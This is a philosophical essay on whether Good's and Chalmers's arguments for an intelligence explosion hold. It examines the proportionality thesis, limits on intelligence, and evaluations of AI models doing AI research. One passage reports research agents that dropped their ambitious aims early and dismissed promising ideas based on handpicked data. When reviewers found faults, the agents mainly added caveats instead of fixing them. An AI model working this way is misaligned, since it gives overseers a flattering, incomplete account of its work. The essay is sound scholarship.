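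Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and the best machine they can create, AI₁, has 110, so δ = 1.1. AI₁ is 1.1 times as intelligent as people, so its design ability is at least 1.1 times theirs, and it can create a machine, AI₂, with at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. AI₂ can then create one with at least 133.1. After n generations the level is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, which is about 9,702 for n = 48 and 10,672 for n = 49, so the forty-ninth machine is the first guaranteed to be at least a hundred times as intelligent as people.

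A hundredfold rise takes log_δ 100 generations, rounded up. The number depends heavily on δ, and so on how far the first machine gets ahead of people. Seven generations are enough if people can create a machine at 200, but it takes 463 if they can only reach 101.

Line 1 makes the large assumption that people can create something above their own level, which combines most of what the equivalence and extension premises were meant to establish. This assumption was false in 2010, when Chalmers published the proof, so "people" has to mean people at some later date. In that case, design ability depends on more than intelligence. Nobody in 1900 could have built a modern computer, and people could a century later mainly because they had more knowledge and better tools. Line 2 is therefore plausible only if AI₁ can use the knowledge and tools its makers had.

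Another problem with line 2 is that it compares AI₁ with people, but the definition requires strict tracking only among systems downstream from people, and people are not downstream from themselves. This allows a countermodel. Suppose people at level 100 can create machines up to 110, and each machine can create machines up to its own level but no higher. People can create something above themselves, as the first condition requires. Strict tracking holds among the machines too, because a machine at 110 exceeds a machine at 105 by the same ratio in intelligence and in design ability. G therefore meets the definition of self-amplifying, but the series ends at 110.

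Chalmers evidently meant to include people, since his proof does. Including them rules out this case, because the machine at 110 would be 10% more intelligent than people without having any more design ability. But the proportionality thesis then has to hold between human and machine designers as well as between one machine and the next, so evidence that more intelligent machines are better designers than less intelligent ones would not be enough.

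Lines 3 and 4 add no assumptions about the world. Line 5 requires strict tracking to hold at every later step, or only for the 49 generations in the example if Chalmers wants just a hundredfold rise. All five lines are about what systems can create, so a conclusion about what they will create needs the condition "absent defeaters" again. Chalmers also includes a premise linking G to other abilities that people care about, so he does not need a single measure of intelligence.

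Neither the proof nor the induction with δ involves time, although under the amplification premise AI++ arrives soon after AI+. Chalmers fills this gap by separately assuming that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the human brain, so that later steps take much less time than the step from people to AI+. In the example, 48 generations remain once AI₁ exists, so fitting them into 30 years would leave seven and a half months for each.

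### Good's starting point and Chalmers's conclusion

AI+ can be ahead of the best human by any margin, however small. Good's ultraintelligent machine is far ahead by definition, so it is much closer to AI++, although Good didn't use the comparison with a mouse and the two definitions don't match exactly. In Good's paragraph, the explosion begins once such a machine exists, whereas Chalmers argues that an explosion would produce roughly that kind of machine.

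Chalmers's argument is harder to make than Good's because it starts with a less intelligent machine, and the definition of AI+ doesn't guarantee that such a machine is good at designing others. A machine slightly more intelligent overall than any human could still be worse at designing machines than a good engineer. So Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis even for the step from AI₁ to AI₂, where Good could appeal to his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

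Good's 1959 lecture is closer to Chalmers, since its argument starts with a machine that is "good enough". Chalmers notes that in principle the series could start even lower, with a system far below human level that could improve itself or design better systems. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 but nobody had yet implemented. Chalmers considers people the clearest practical example of a system that can start the process, and isn't sure that any less intelligent system could.

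Good also had a shortcut that Chalmers doesn't use. If he was right that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only double what a machine of ordinary human ability does, people could get from AI to something like AI++ by spending more, without a series of machines designing machines. Good did expect such a series afterward, and he wrote in his paper's opening summary that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". But this is a forecast about what will design them, and it doesn't supply the missing inductive step.

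Good's claim is conditional, while Chalmers's first two premises are meant to show that a machine able to start the explosion will come, though his conclusion makes an exception for defeaters. Chalmers also drops Good's "unquestionably" and thinks there is "at least a prima facie case" that several cognitive abilities will explode absent defeaters. A prima facie case stands unless someone finds a good enough reason against it.

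In 2012, Chalmers suggested that speed and numbers alone might be enough, even if intelligence has a limit not far above the human level. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought the gap between that being and us would be at least as wide as the gap between a human and a dog, if not a human and a mouse. A copy of the same team would have to run about 160 million times faster to do this through speed alone. This route doesn't need the proportionality thesis, but it is no longer Good's argument, because it doesn't require any machine to design one more intelligent than itself.

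## Does greater intelligence bring proportionately greater ability to design intelligent machines?

Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the "most crucial assumption" in his argument for the amplification premise. If the thesis is true, a system 10% more intelligent than another can create machines at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can create. Everything else in his inductive step is true by definition, so the thesis is the only part of the step that could be empirically false.

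Chalmers lists three ways this premise could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, the gains may diminish, or intelligence may be a poor guide to design ability, so that "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers". The last problem could stop the series at the first machine, even if intelligence had no limit and much remained to be discovered.

### How exact does the proportion have to be?

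Chalmers needs the thesis in full for a series that rises without limit, but a hundredfold rise takes slightly less.

Go back to the example in which people at 100 create a machine at 110. Suppose that each 1% increase in intelligence brings only about k% more design ability, where k is a little below 1:

design ability = 110 × (intelligence / 100)^k

If k is 0.9, the machine at 110 can still create a better one, at just under 120. But the gains shrink each time, and the series never passes 259. In general, it approaches 100 × 1.1^(1/(1 − k)):

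| k | Level the series approaches |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 121 |
| 0.9 | 259 |
| 0.95 | 673 |
| 0.98 | 11,739 |
| 1 | no limit |

A hundredfold rise means reaching 10,000. With k at 0.98, the series takes 168 machines to get there instead of 49. With k at 0.95, it levels off at less than seven times the human level. Nobody can measure intelligence or design ability finely enough to tell these two cases apart. If the first step is bigger, k can be lower. For example, if people can create a machine at 200, a k of 0.85 is just enough to reach 10,000.

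### Turing and the average human

Chalmers defends the thesis in only a few lines. He expects a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to gains well above 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average human. He considers the gap in their design abilities relatively small, yet it seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

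Thorstad points out that the remark about breakthroughs only restates the thesis, so the comparison with Turing is the only evidence. He objects that this comparison covers a single, very favourable moment. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available and nobody had run into shortages or bottlenecks. Thorstad grants that the thesis held then but denies that it will keep holding through a long process of self-improvement, and he has separate reasons for expecting growth to slow.

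This objection doesn't show the thesis is false, and the two philosophers partly disagree about the burden of proof. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case. Thorstad thinks a claim of such long and rapid growth starts out implausible and needs very strong support. Since Chalmers needs the thesis to hold through dozens of steps, all beyond anything observed, it seems fair to ask him for more than one favourable example.

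Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. The thesis concerns how design ability changes as intelligence rises, but Chalmers's comparison starts from a difference in design ability. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Even if there were few such people, the objection holds as long as some people about as intelligent as Turing could not have done his work, perhaps because they had trained in a different field. Turing's years of training in mathematical logic may explain as much of his success as his intelligence does.

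The comparison is also weak because one side produces a computer and the other produces nothing, which gives no ratio to measure. A small difference in ability often decides whether someone can do a thing at all. Of two swimmers who can manage 80 and 100 metres, only the second can cross a river 90 metres wide. This shows that small differences can matter a great deal, but not how much further a swimmer gets for each 10% of extra stamina.

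### Can Chalmers replace intelligence with design ability?

Chalmers's proof works for any ability that amplifies itself, so he could answer the charge of sliding between two abilities by using only design ability. His example would then be that Turing had slightly more design ability than average and created a system with far more of it. Thorstad replies that this answer fails. It isn't obvious that the systems Turing designed had any design ability, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, since his work looks like good evidence that he was far better.

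Logically, though, the replacement does remove the slide. But Chalmers now has to show that a better designer can create proportionately better designers, not just more intelligent machines. Suppose people can create machines up to 110 on the intelligence scale, while the first AI+ can create machines up to 130. The AI+ is clearly the better designer. But if all the machines it can create are excellent at mathematics but very bad at engineering, the series ends with them.

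Defining a system's design ability as the highest level of design ability it can give to a machine would close this gap. The thesis would hold automatically, because the two quantities it compares would be the same. But the definition would also make it impossible for anyone to create a machine above their own level, which is the first step in Chalmers's proof.

Design ability therefore needs an independent measure. Chalmers suggests programming ability, and finds it "not unreasonable" to think that better programmers can create better programmers in turn. This claim is much more testable than the original one about intelligence, but it is still empirical, and the comparison with Turing does very little to support it.

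### Being good at a task and getting better at it

Toby Walsh objects that arguments for a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. His objection applies even to a machine that is excellent at every task. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, had already given an example of the difference. A system that buys more memory will perform better, but it will be no better at improving itself. For that, it would have to do something like engineer a faster type of memory. Yampolskiy had also mentioned the argument that human-level ability may not be enough for self-improvement, since human programmers have access to their own source code, their DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

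Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligent system by definition surpasses humans in every domain, including AI research. Such a system could improve its successor up to whatever limits theory and physics impose. But he concedes that such improvement is speculative, and he rates this objection as probably the strongest of Walsh's six.

The reply has some force for Good's ultraintelligent machine, which is also by definition far better than people at everything. But a machine could be far better than people at AI research and still be far from able to reach the physical limits. The reply doesn't help Chalmers, whose series starts with a machine that may be barely more intelligent than the best human. He has to explain how that machine leads to superintelligence, so he can't appeal to the research skills that a superintelligent machine would have.

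Walsh's distinction shows only that the ability to improve could lag behind other abilities. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, examine whether it does in large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind current chatbots. They conclude that nearly all existing self-improvement methods make a system better at its tasks within a fixed framework and then level off. In Self-Refine, for instance, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. However, some of the main results they cite are from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now.

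### A proof that the designer is more intelligent

The critics discussed so far argue that the thesis lacks support. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, goes further and describes a mathematical model in which a designer is always more intelligent than the machine it designs, as long as the designer knows the machine's code and knows that everything the machine claims to know is true.

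The machines in Alexander's model are highly idealised:

- Each one is cut off from the world and spends eternity listing what it knows in a formal language.
- A computer program could produce the same list.
- Everything on the list is true, and each machine knows all the logical consequences of what it knows.

Alexander measures their intelligence with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers into the infinite. The ordinal ω (omega) comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω · 2, ω² and so on. A program can name an ordinal by printing other programs. A program that prints nothing names 0, and a program that prints only names of ordinals names the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. So a program that prints only a name for 0 names 1, and one that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω.

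No single method reaches every ordinal that a program can name. Alexander thinks reaching higher ones takes pattern-spotting, creativity and generalisation, so he considers them a good measure of intelligence. He defines a machine's intelligence as the smallest ordinal above all those whose names it recognises as ordinal names.

Now suppose machine A designs machine B, and A knows B's code and truthfulness. The proof runs as follows:

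1. Since A knows B's code, A can find a program P that prints every name B will ever recognise.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything P prints really is the name of an ordinal.
3. All the machines are assumed to know the rule that a program that prints only names is itself a name, so A knows that P names an ordinal.
4. That ordinal is above every ordinal whose name B recognises, and A recognises its name. So A is more intelligent than B.

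A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, so a series of machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next must also end. This holds even if one rejects ordinals as a measure of intelligence, because the result concerns only what the machines know about one another.

If real designers were like this, no machine would create one better than itself, and the proportionality thesis would have no gains in intelligence to apply to. A single person could not design an AI+ either. Alexander writes that the result seems "to disprove, or at least severely limit" the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but elsewhere he says more cautiously that an explosion is at least not "a foregone conclusion". He also considers the reply that B will learn new things after A has built it. He answers that B has made only finitely many observations at any given time, and someone could tell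 A exactly what they were.

Alexander allows an exception for designers who work together. If S writes one part of a new machine's code, T writes the rest, and each keeps its part secret from the other, neither knows the full code. The proof then doesn't apply, and the new machine may be more intelligent than both. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin Law in biology, according to which no endless chain of organisms can reproduce only asexually. Large engineering projects come close to this exception even without secrecy, because no single engineer knows all the code. But one could treat the whole team as a single designer that knows all the code, and then the proof would apply to the team.

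The bigger problem is that the machines in the proof have unlimited time. A programmer can write a chess program that always beats her. With unlimited time, she could work through its code by hand and find every move it would make, so in a model without time limits she would be at least as good as her program. Good's argument is about machines that outdo their makers in practice, and a proof that ignores time can't rule them out.

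Requiring a designer to know that its machine is truthful is also demanding. The developers of a language model have all its code, but they can't guarantee that everything it asserts will be true, and much of what current models assert is false. A designer in Alexander's model could likewise create a machine more intelligent than itself if it gave up that guarantee. It couldn't fully trust the machine's conclusions, but that doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

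Zhang and colleagues recount that the mathematician John von Neumann, in work that began in the late 1940s, suggested that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while above it the process "can become explosive". He linked this threshold to a machine's ability to reproduce itself using a stored description of its own structure. But he never precisely defined what he meant by complexity, so we can't use his suggestion to determine whether people or any current machines are above the threshold.

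### Speed and copying instead of proportionality

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued for superintelligence on different grounds, the advantages that software has over brains. Once an AI has roughly human ability, people can run it on more and faster hardware, copy it many times, and edit its code. *The Singularity May Be Near* ends with a similar list, which includes the ability to work without breaks or sleep.

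Like the speed and numbers in Chalmers's 2012 suggestion, these advantages don't require the proportionality thesis. If an AI as able as a good engineer ran 100 times as fast as a brain, it would do a century of thinking every year. Just by buying computers, people could run 1,000 copies and get 100,000 years of engineering thought per year at the same level of ability.

Walsh doubts that speed helps in this way, since "speed alone does not bring increased intelligence". He calls this the argument of the fast-thinking dog, because a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher on them, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. He admits that this will remain speculation until someone can test it on a simulated dog.

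Walsh could be right about the dog without refuting Muehlhauser and Salamon, because extra speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do. A dog would probably produce no mathematics in a century of thought, while humans have produced a great deal in that time and also invented the computer. A much faster AI of human ability could do centuries of such work in a few years without becoming more intelligent, except where it had to wait for experiments.

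Muehlhauser and Salamon reach something like Good's conclusion with only part of his argument. Good's machine outpaces its makers because it is better at designing machines, whereas their AI can do so while merely matching its makers' ability, because there are more copies of it and it runs faster. By Chalmers's definitions, their AI might not count as AI+, since he assumes that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence.

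Muehlhauser and Salamon expected machines to improve their own software. At that point their argument also relies on Good's loop, which needs some version of the proportionality thesis to keep going. Speed and copying make the loop easier to start and give each machine more time to find the next improvement. But if 1% more intelligence brings only 0.5% more design ability, finding improvements faster only makes the series reach its ceiling sooner.

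### Are more capable AI models better AI developers?

When Chalmers compared Turing with an average human, only people designed computers. AI models now do some AI development work, so researchers can compare weaker and stronger models on the same task.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company repeats with each of its new Claude models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

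These are a company's figures for its own products. The goal and the measure of success were also fixed in advance, so Claude only had to rewrite the code, time it and try again. A second test comes closer to research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged which next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. These results suggest that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but they don't show that the model has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly.

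In a larger project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

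Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without a fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote as they would a conference submission.

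The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions very similar to those of the original authors, but then dismissed them based on small, handpicked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

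Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, which may have made them harsher. But the scores were so low that bias alone seems unlikely to explain them.

The two sets of results are compatible. Kirgis and colleagues themselves list other evaluations in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score. Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but argues that this may not matter much, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The rejected papers are some evidence against this argument, because the agents started with reasonable ideas but went wrong in the ordinary work of testing them properly and noticing when an approach had failed.

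Like the comparison with Turing, all of this evidence covers only a narrow range of intelligence. Anthropic's tests cover about a year of models, while the thesis has to hold for machines far beyond them. Kirgis and colleagues measured the ability of two models at a single point in time and didn't test whether design ability rises with intelligence from one model to the next. They plan follow-up tests with newer models, which could begin to show whether it does.

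The tests also don't measure design ability, which depends on how intelligent a machine a system can create. Code that runs 52 times as fast doesn't train a model that is 52 times as intelligent. The rise from 3 to 52 also can't show that the gain was proportionate to the increase in intelligence without a separate measure of how much more intelligent Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training another model and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. This is closer to one machine creating another, but the new model was smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Good's argument requires a machine that can create one better than itself.

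## Does the argument need improvement to have no ceiling?

Chalmers's proof concludes that intelligence rises without limit. But he accepts that this can't happen if current physics is right, or even if the universe just has finite energy. He therefore needs a version of the argument that doesn't depend on unlimited growth.

"No ceiling" can mean three different things:

- No maximum: whatever level of intelligence a machine has, a higher level is possible.
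- No levelling off: the series of machines doesn't flatten out below the maximum, if there is one.
- No gap: the series never reaches a machine that can't design a better one even though better machines are possible.

None of these guarantees the others. Even if intelligence has no maximum, the series that stays below 243 still levels off. A series can also stop at a gap. Suppose that each machine up to 300 can design a slightly better one, but every machine above 300 depends on principles that no machine at 300 could discover. The series then ends at 300, even if much better machines are possible.

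The unrestricted version of Chalmers's argument needs all three claims. If there is a highest possible level of intelligence, some machine will be the last in the series, and the inductive step is false for that machine.

### When do shrinking gains add up without limit?

Suppose people score 100, the first machine is ahead of them by a fraction g₁, the second is ahead of the first by a fraction g₂, and so on. The nth machine then scores

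100 × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)

If the fractions add up to S, this score is at least 100 × (1 + S) and at most 100 × e^S, where e is about 2.718. So intelligence rises without limit if and only if S does.

Ord gives a similar condition, called the boundlessness condition, for the amounts that a system gains. A system meets it if it gains 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The total eventually passes any number because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four fractions, the next eight, and so on.

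Percentage gains can shrink in the same way, from 10% to 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n. Intelligence also grows without limit in this series, but after 1,000 generations it has only about doubled. The table compares this series with three others, all starting with human intelligence set at 100.

| Gains | Limit | Generations for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | none | 49 |
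| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by n) | none | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10%, 9.9%, 9.8%, 9.7% … (each gain 99% of the last) | about 1.7 million | 65 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (each gain half the last) | about 121 | never |

At one generation per second, 6 × 10¹⁹ generations would take nearly two trillion years, so a series can grow without limit and still be too slow for an explosion. A hundredfold rise in 65 generations is possible even in a series that has a limit.

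Ord points out that you can't tell from a process's returns over a finite period whether it will explode, so early results can't settle which kind of series we are in.

### How far away does the ceiling have to be?

Chalmers deals with this problem by limiting the number of steps. If he needs only a hundredfold rise and each gain is 10%, it doesn't matter whether a fiftieth machine is possible. He can give up the claim that there is no maximum, which is much harder to believe than that the maximum is distant. The series only has to avoid levelling off or meeting a gap before it reaches 10,000.

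The ceiling may have to be higher if people care about an ability other than the one that amplifies itself. Chalmers gives an example in which the self-amplifying ability must rise a thousandfold for the other to rise a hundredfold. With gains of 10% per generation, that thousandfold rise takes 73 generations and needs a ceiling of at least 100,000.

Good's argument also requires a higher ceiling, because his explosion starts with a machine that is already far more intelligent than people. If the ceiling were just above that machine's intelligence, no explosion would follow.

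A distant ceiling has little effect on early growth. Ord illustrates this with the standard equation for growth that levels off:

rate of growth = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the system's ability, K is the ceiling, and k is the percentage growth rate when A is very small. Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of k × (1 − A/K). This rate is 99% of k when ability is at 1% of the ceiling, and still 90% of k at 10% of the ceiling. A tenfold rise between those two levels would therefore look almost like unlimited growth. But A never quite reaches K, so a hundredfold rise would need a ceiling more than a hundred times the starting level.

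### Are people already near the limit?

Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is close to the limits set by physics and computation. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest possible level of intelligence. McDermott had remarked that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible, and in 2012 Chalmers added that it would be surprising even if the two were close.

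This is an argument from coincidence, and it works well against a ceiling at 101 or 105. It is much weaker against a ceiling at 500, which wouldn't be much of a coincidence but would still rule out a hundredfold rise. Chalmers doesn't estimate how high intelligence can go.

A critic could also say that it would be no coincidence if human intelligence were near a ceiling, because evolution often pushes a trait close to the limit of what a body can support. But those limits, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal, mostly apply to brains and not to computers, which can be as big as a warehouse.

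In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argues that the laws of physics probably rule out infinite intelligence, but that today's computers are very far from physical limits. Turning the whole planet into the most efficient possible computer would still produce a vastly different world. He adds that engineering difficulties could stop the process well before it reached those limits. Physics therefore gives good reason to suspect that intelligence has a maximum, but the physical limits are too far off to threaten Chalmers's restricted argument.

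Ord lists several ceilings, some much lower than others. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. It would also have limited resources, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars and expanding beyond it would be slow. These limits count against the claim that improvement has no maximum.

The lower ceilings on his list make it more likely that the series levels off early:

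- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program running on the same hardware.
- The available training data may lack information that a machine needs, especially things that people can't put into words.
- The first AI in the series may have limitations that stall its successors too.

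An explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence, and Ord warns against assuming that the resulting system would be perfectly rational or know everything.

Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, to end this decade, and that most of the rest think it has already ended. These forecasts are evidence that one source of gains will level off, but they don't settle how intelligent a machine could be, and Thorstad doesn't claim that physics makes an intelligence explosion impossible. Further gains would have to come from different hardware, more of the same hardware, or better software. Hutter doubts that better software could produce an explosion on a fixed amount of computing power, though he gives little argument for this.

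### Does computational complexity set a limit?

In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) objected to Chalmers on the basis of computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem takes as it gets larger. He concluded that there are no "extendible methods" in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. One NP problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. If the list has 100 forty-digit numbers, anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ selections to try.

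This problem is NP-complete, which means a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, McDermott's theorem rules out extendible methods as he defines them.

Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require as much as his definition does. The definition requires each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with that size growing at each step. People have designed better and better computers without being able to solve all such problems quickly, partly because a good approximate solution is often enough.

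If McDermott's objection worked, it would show that improvement by a single method must level off, but Chalmers expects machines to keep finding new methods. Also, the distinction between P and NP concerns problems that grow without limit, so it can't rule out the 49 or 65 improvements that a hundredfold rise might take.

Complexity could still make the gains small. If a program has to try every selection from the list, ten times as much computing power lets it handle only three or four more numbers in the same time. A series of machines would make only small gains if designing a more intelligent machine were mostly a search of this kind, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

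### Local maxima

A designer who makes only small improvements can reach a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist. A local maximum would create a gap in the series.

Chalmers thinks local maxima are unlikely to stop machines near the human level, because intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways. A design with only one adjustable feature is at a local maximum if turning that feature up or down makes it worse, but a design with thousands is at one only if no small change to any of them, alone or in combination, would improve it.

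Having many possible directions for improvement makes it less likely that any particular design is a local maximum. But a designer that keeps making small improvements will stop at the first local maximum it reaches, so the argument depends on how high that maximum is. The many directions give some reason to hope that it is high, but they don't give a figure to compare with a hundredfold rise.

Chalmers's other answer is that designers can go beyond small changes by "hill-leaping", his term for spotting a promising kind of design some distance away and going straight to it. Engineers did something like this when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. Chalmers treats extending a single method as ordinary hill-climbing, so hill-leaping is also part of his answer to McDermott. He accepts that some kinds of design might be unreachable either way, but expects hill-climbing and hill-leaping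 together to produce machines far beyond ordinary human abilities.

Leaping to a higher hill is the better answer, because it works even if the nearest hill is low. But someone has to find the higher hill first, and that may take more intelligence than any machine on the lower hill has. This problem is most pressing for brain emulation, because an emulated brain starts from the same point as the evolved human brain. AI built by another method might start on a different hill.

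### An intelligence scale that ends at 1

Hutter's main argument contradicts the claim that intelligence has no maximum. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally scores every agent between 0 and 1. The score is the agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines can approach its score but never match it.

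At face value, Hutter says, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, for example, nobody could play better than a perfect strategy, however fast their computer was. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end is hopeless in practice. Chess programs can therefore keep improving even though there is a limit to how well anyone can play.

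Whether the limit blocks Chalmers's argument depends on where humans are on the scale. If they score 0.001, a machine a hundred times as intelligent scores only 0.1, but if they score 0.02, even AIXI is only 50 times as intelligent. Hutter doesn't give humans a score. He doubts that they are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals and sees no good argument that they are, but says he can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, so he finds it plausible that the progression continues well beyond humans.

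He also describes a low ceiling, with people not far below it. The most intelligent machines would then differ from people mainly in speed and in the information they had, so people could record what the machines did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. Chalmers's AI++ would be very different, because it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and a mouse can't follow a human conversation at any speed.

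Changing the scale can remove the ceiling. Hutter considers replacing a chess program's score I with 1/(1 − I), which turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. The new scale has no upper limit, although the programs and their moves are the same. He finds the original scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to a score seems to make a program only slightly more intelligent. But he suggests that tiny differences near the top might decide which machine wins, as split seconds do in a race.

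The choice of scale also affects whether a hundredfold rise is possible. If people score 0.5 on the original scale, no machine can be more than twice as intelligent as people. On the new scale, people score 2, and a machine that scored 0.995 on the original scale scores 200.

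## Does the argument need a single measure of intelligence?

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't use a scale of intelligence. It requires the machine to far surpass the best human at every intellectual activity, so each activity can be checked separately, without deciding how much chess should count relative to poetry.

For most of his argument, Chalmers assumes that every system's intelligence can be expressed as a number. He needs this assumption because his inductive step is about machines that are 10% more intelligent than others, and his conclusion is about machines far above the human level.

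### What a number buys and what it costs

Suppose machine A scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at vision, and machine B scores 50 at both. Neither is better at both activities, so comparing them activity by activity doesn't rank them. A single number for each machine's intelligence would rank one above the other or make them equal. Chalmers can also use such numbers to talk about proportion, add up the gains of many generations, and define "far greater" as a fixed multiple of human intelligence.

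A single number also lets a machine count as AI+ even if it is weak at some tasks. Under Good's definition, a machine is not ultraintelligent if people remain better than it at even one intellectual activity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect people to remain better at some activities for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. If they are right, machines may never meet Good's definition, no matter how much they change the world.

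Combining abilities into one score requires someone to choose the weights. If mathematics and vision count equally, A averages 55 and B averages 50, so A is more intelligent. If vision counts double, A falls to about 43 and B is ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no principled way to choose, because any formula for combining abilities has an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale for it to grow on.

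This objection doesn't affect Good's first machine, because a machine that beats people at every activity scores higher than they do under any choice of weights. The weights matter for an AI+ that is barely ahead of the best human, and for a series in which each machine is better than its designer at some things and worse at others.

### Did Good assume one general intelligence?

Thorstad thinks the natural reading of Good assumes a clear concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. Good's definition doesn't require this, but the rest of his paragraph is closer to Thorstad's reading. The phrase "intelligence explosion" and the claim that human intelligence would be "left far behind" both seem to describe a rise in one quantity.

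These phrases could be shorthand for an explosion in every intellectual activity at once. Good's argument would then need no overall scale, but its inductive step would be much harder to defend. Each machine would have to design one that is better than itself at everything, or at least worse at nothing. A successor that was far better at engineering but slightly worse at music wouldn't count as a better machine. Good expects better machines only because the first one is good at design, which doesn't ensure that its successors will improve at everything else. So either his conclusion assumes a single scale that his definition doesn't supply, or his argument requires improvement in every activity.

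Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, because he thinks the growth assumptions are easier to refute. He lists the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn among those who doubt the concept. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, Nunn thinks intelligence is hard to define because information depends on its context.

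Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, also objects that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". It proves too much because, if it worked, the singularity would already have happened. Prinz relies on Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they will probably create far more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them.

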